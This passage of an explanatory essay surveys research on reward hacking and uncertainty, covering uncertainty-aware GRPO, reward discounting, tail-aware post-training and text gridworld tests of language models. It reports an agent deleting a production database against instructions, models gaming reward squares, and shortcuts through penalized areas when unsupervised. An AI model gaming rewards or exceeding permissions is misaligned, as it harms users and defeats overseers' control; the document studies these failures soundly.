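Yu and colleagues had trained the second network only on grade-school mathematics, so it was useful well beyond its training data. But on the other two sets, picking the least novel answer and ignoring the reward model worked best. This suggests that the reward model was poor there and that unusual answers were mostly wrong. As in Lavaland, avoiding the unfamiliar worked well because little of it was good. The test does not show how many good but unusual responses the penalty would reject in a task like creative writing.

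Another approach is to have the reward model predict a range. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) applies this to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. It then makes responses with positive results more likely and the others less likely. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a brief tip, and the reward model gives 8 points to a good answer and 20 to a long, repetitive one. The score of 20 raises the average of the four responses to 9, so GRPO makes the good answer less likely.

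Pan and colleagues give responses with wide estimated reward ranges less influence on training, and they report less reward hacking than with standard GRPO. They also prove that the ranges contain the true reward at a chosen rate, but the proof requires new responses to be statistically interchangeable with those used for calibration. Training changes the responses, so the guarantee is weakest for the unusual responses that lead to reward hacking.

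*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the language model to earn a high reward while training the reward model to give that language model a low one. The aim is a reward model pessimistic enough that developers could drop the penalty for moving away from the original language model.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

Disagreement among people is another possible warning sign. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines it with disagreement among networks. The agent has five estimates of an action's long-term value and reward ratings from three simulated annotators. It picks the action with the highest

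μ / (1 + λ(α·σₘ + β·σₕ))

where μ is the average value estimate, σₘ is the standard deviation of the estimates and σₕ is the standard deviation of the ratings. The constants λ, α and β set how much each kind of disagreement matters.

In the main tests, the agent crosses a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Some squares are traps that give 4 points per visit but are bad under the true objective. On a 10 × 10 grid with three traps, a standard agent visited them about 4,290 times in its last 100 episodes, and the cautious agent visited them 274 times, or 93.6 percent less often. On a smaller grid with one trap, measuring both kinds of disagreement without discounting reduced visits only from 16.2 to 13.5. Discounting for disagreement among the value estimates alone reduced them to 4, and discounting for both kinds reduced them to about 0.

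The cautious agent probably did not do its job, however. It collected an average of 1.23 points on the large grid. Going straight to the goal takes 18 steps and loses 0.1 points per step, so an agent that did this without touching a trap would collect 8.2. The cautious agent must often have failed to reach the goal. On the smaller grid, its observed return was 9.1 but its true return was −4.0, which is what an agent gets for wandering until the 40-step limit. Singha reports a gap of 3.2 between the two returns, but they differ by 13.1.

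The simulated annotators also made the traps easy to identify. One gave ratings with a standard deviation of 1.0 at traps and 0.2 elsewhere, so the ratings varied most at the squares the agent had to avoid. For a feature nobody has considered, people may instead all give the same careless answer.

Another problem is that the formula can favor a worse, more uncertain action when values are negative. With the paper's settings, λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5, an action with a certain value of −2 scores −2. An action with an average value of −10 and both standard deviations at 4.5 scores −10/10 = −1, so the agent prefers the second action. Singha assumes a positive average value when proving that uncertainty lowers the score. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation would avoid this problem.

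### Rare harm behind ordinary requests

Agents that use software tools can cause irreversible harm while carrying out a harmless request. Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, mention a coding agent that deleted a user's production database in 2025, despite being told not to change any code without approval. They argue that ordinary training encourages such recklessness. Acting without checking usually succeeds and saves effort, so it can earn a higher average reward than checking first, even if it occasionally ends in disaster.

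Their method, tail-aware post-training (TAP), replaces the average reward with the entropic risk measure that Santos and colleagues apply to costs. TAP standardizes the rewards within each group, as GRPO does, and then weights each run in proportion to exp(−θz), where z is the run's standardized reward and θ, the degree of caution, is 2. The signal for reinforcing run i is 1 − G·wᵢ, where G is the number of runs in the group and wᵢ is run i's share of the total weight.

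Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times. In four runs it acts directly and earns 1 point, in three it checks first and earns 0.8, and in one it acts directly and causes harm, scoring −9.

| Run | Reward | GRPO signal | TAP signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts directly, no harm | 1 | +0.40 | +0.98 |
| Checks first | 0.8 | +0.34 | +0.98 |
| Acts directly, causes harm | −9 | −2.64 | −6.87 |

Making the penalty for harm ten times as large would barely change GRPO's signal for the harmful run, from −2.64 to −2.65, because the standard deviation grows along with the penalty. When nothing goes wrong, both methods discourage checking. If five runs act directly and three check first, TAP discourages it about a quarter more strongly than GRPO. But in the group with the harmful run, TAP's total push toward checking is almost three times as strong as GRPO's, so training with TAP can still favor checking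 overall when harmful runs are much rarer.

Dong and colleagues built a benchmark, SafeTask, with 1,295 tasks from 64 areas of business. Every request is harmless, but in about 12 percent of episodes a hidden hazard makes it dangerous to act directly. They also adapted CAPE-Bench, in which a hidden fact determines whether the agent has permission to act. The table shows how often three models caused harm when the hazard was present.

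| Benchmark and model | Before training | After GRPO | After TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeTask, Qwen3-8B | 91.6% | 99.7% | 66.5% |
| SafeTask, OLMo-3-7B | 84.8% | 99.3% | 81.6% |
| SafeTask, Gemma-3-4B | 78.9% | 99.0% | 56.9% |
| CAPE-Bench, Qwen3-8B | 31.2% | 86.3% | 0.0% |
| CAPE-Bench, OLMo-3-7B | 34.4% | 86.1% | 27.9% |
| CAPE-Bench, Gemma-3-4B | 50.6% | 98.6% | 25.4% |

Every model became more dangerous after training with GRPO and safer after training with TAP. With TAP, the models still completed at least 94 percent of the SafeTask episodes without a hazard, so they did not become safer by refusing to work. On CAPE-Bench, Qwen3-8B learned to ask for permission almost every time.

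Even so, all three models caused harm in more than half of the hazardous SafeTask episodes. Instructing OLMo-3-7B to check before changing or deleting data, without any training, lowered its harm rate to 80.0 percent, slightly better than TAP. The models are also small and far less capable than the leading ones.

TAP deals with uncertainty about the situation more than about the objective. The agent does not know whether a hazard is present, but its training reward penalizes the harm whenever it happens, so the designers must already have thought of it. If they had left the harm out of the reward, the harmful run in the example would have earned 1 point like the other direct runs, and TAP would have encouraged it just as much.

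### What language models already know

The lava robot's only information about lava comes from its designer. A language model is trained on text that covers how lava burns things, how people treasure photographs and how little they mind losing old dust, so it might be able to supply the features a designer forgot, along with a sensible prior on their weights.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. Çağatan and Zhao converted a set of classic safety gridworlds to text and tested four models on them, including GPT-5-mini and a version of Qwen3 that reasons before it acts. The prompt showed the grid and the available actions but did not explain the task, the rewards or the dangers. The models still recognized squares marked L as lava, and GPT-5-mini planned routes around them.

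Models that recognized the lava still did not reliably avoid it. In one run, GPT-5-mini misjudged its position, thought it was lined up with a safe gap and moved up into the lava. Its average score in that environment was about −34, where the maximum is around 40. The reasoning version of Qwen3 did best, with −6.5. All four models are well behind current ones, which may track their position better.

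The models did worse at inferring what the designer wanted when the observed reward left something out. In one environment, they took a shortcut through a penalized area whether or not a supervisor was present to enforce the penalty. GPT-5-mini earned an observed reward of 28.1 there but scored 13.4 on the hidden objective. In a boat race, it stepped on and off the same reward square instead of completing laps. The reasoning version of Qwen3 completed laps without any instructions, so some models can infer the purpose of a task from its layout.

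Qwen3 did well in a test of whether an agent resists being switched off, but only because it mistook the interruption square for something to collect. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models directly on the observed rewards, which widened the gap between observed and hidden performance because the models settled on locally rewarding strategies before they found safer ones.

These experiments tested whether models act on what they know, not whether they can list features a designer has forgotten. A model that can name a feature can still fail to act on it. In Brazilek and colleagues' simulated harvest, most of the reasoning models spared animals only when the briefing mentioned morality. A designer might therefore get more from a language model by asking it for missing features before writing the objective than by relying on it to take them into account during the task.

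A language model's answers could serve as the prior in inverse reward design, where the posterior on an unfamiliar feature comes from the prior. In the first lava example, a robot that maximizes average reward takes the detour once it thinks the chance of lava is above 1 percent, so the language model's estimate would not have to be accurate. This robot could also pick up an unfamiliar pot of gold, which a robot that plans for the worst case would avoid.

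An informative prior could thus replace some of the pessimism. It could also make pessimism more practical by removing absurd candidates. In the household example, one candidate that rewarded preserving the old dust pattern was enough to stop the robot from sweeping. The designer could probably use a language model to recognize that nobody holds that preference. But each deletion might also remove an unusual preference that somebody does hold. If the candidates instead covered every harm the model could generate, the robot would again do nothing.

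Asking a model several times may not help much, for the same reason that reward-model ensembles fail. If each answer had a 10 percent chance of omitting an important feature, five answers would all omit it once in 100,000 cases if the omissions were independent, but 10 percent of the time if they came from a gap in the training data. Different models may share the gap, since they learn from much of the same text. The designer may also share it, because the text reflects what people have already thought to write down.

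The agent also has to detect whatever the language model lists. A warning about heat wouldn't help the robot that sees only colors unless someone gave it a thermometer or taught it which colors tend to be hot.
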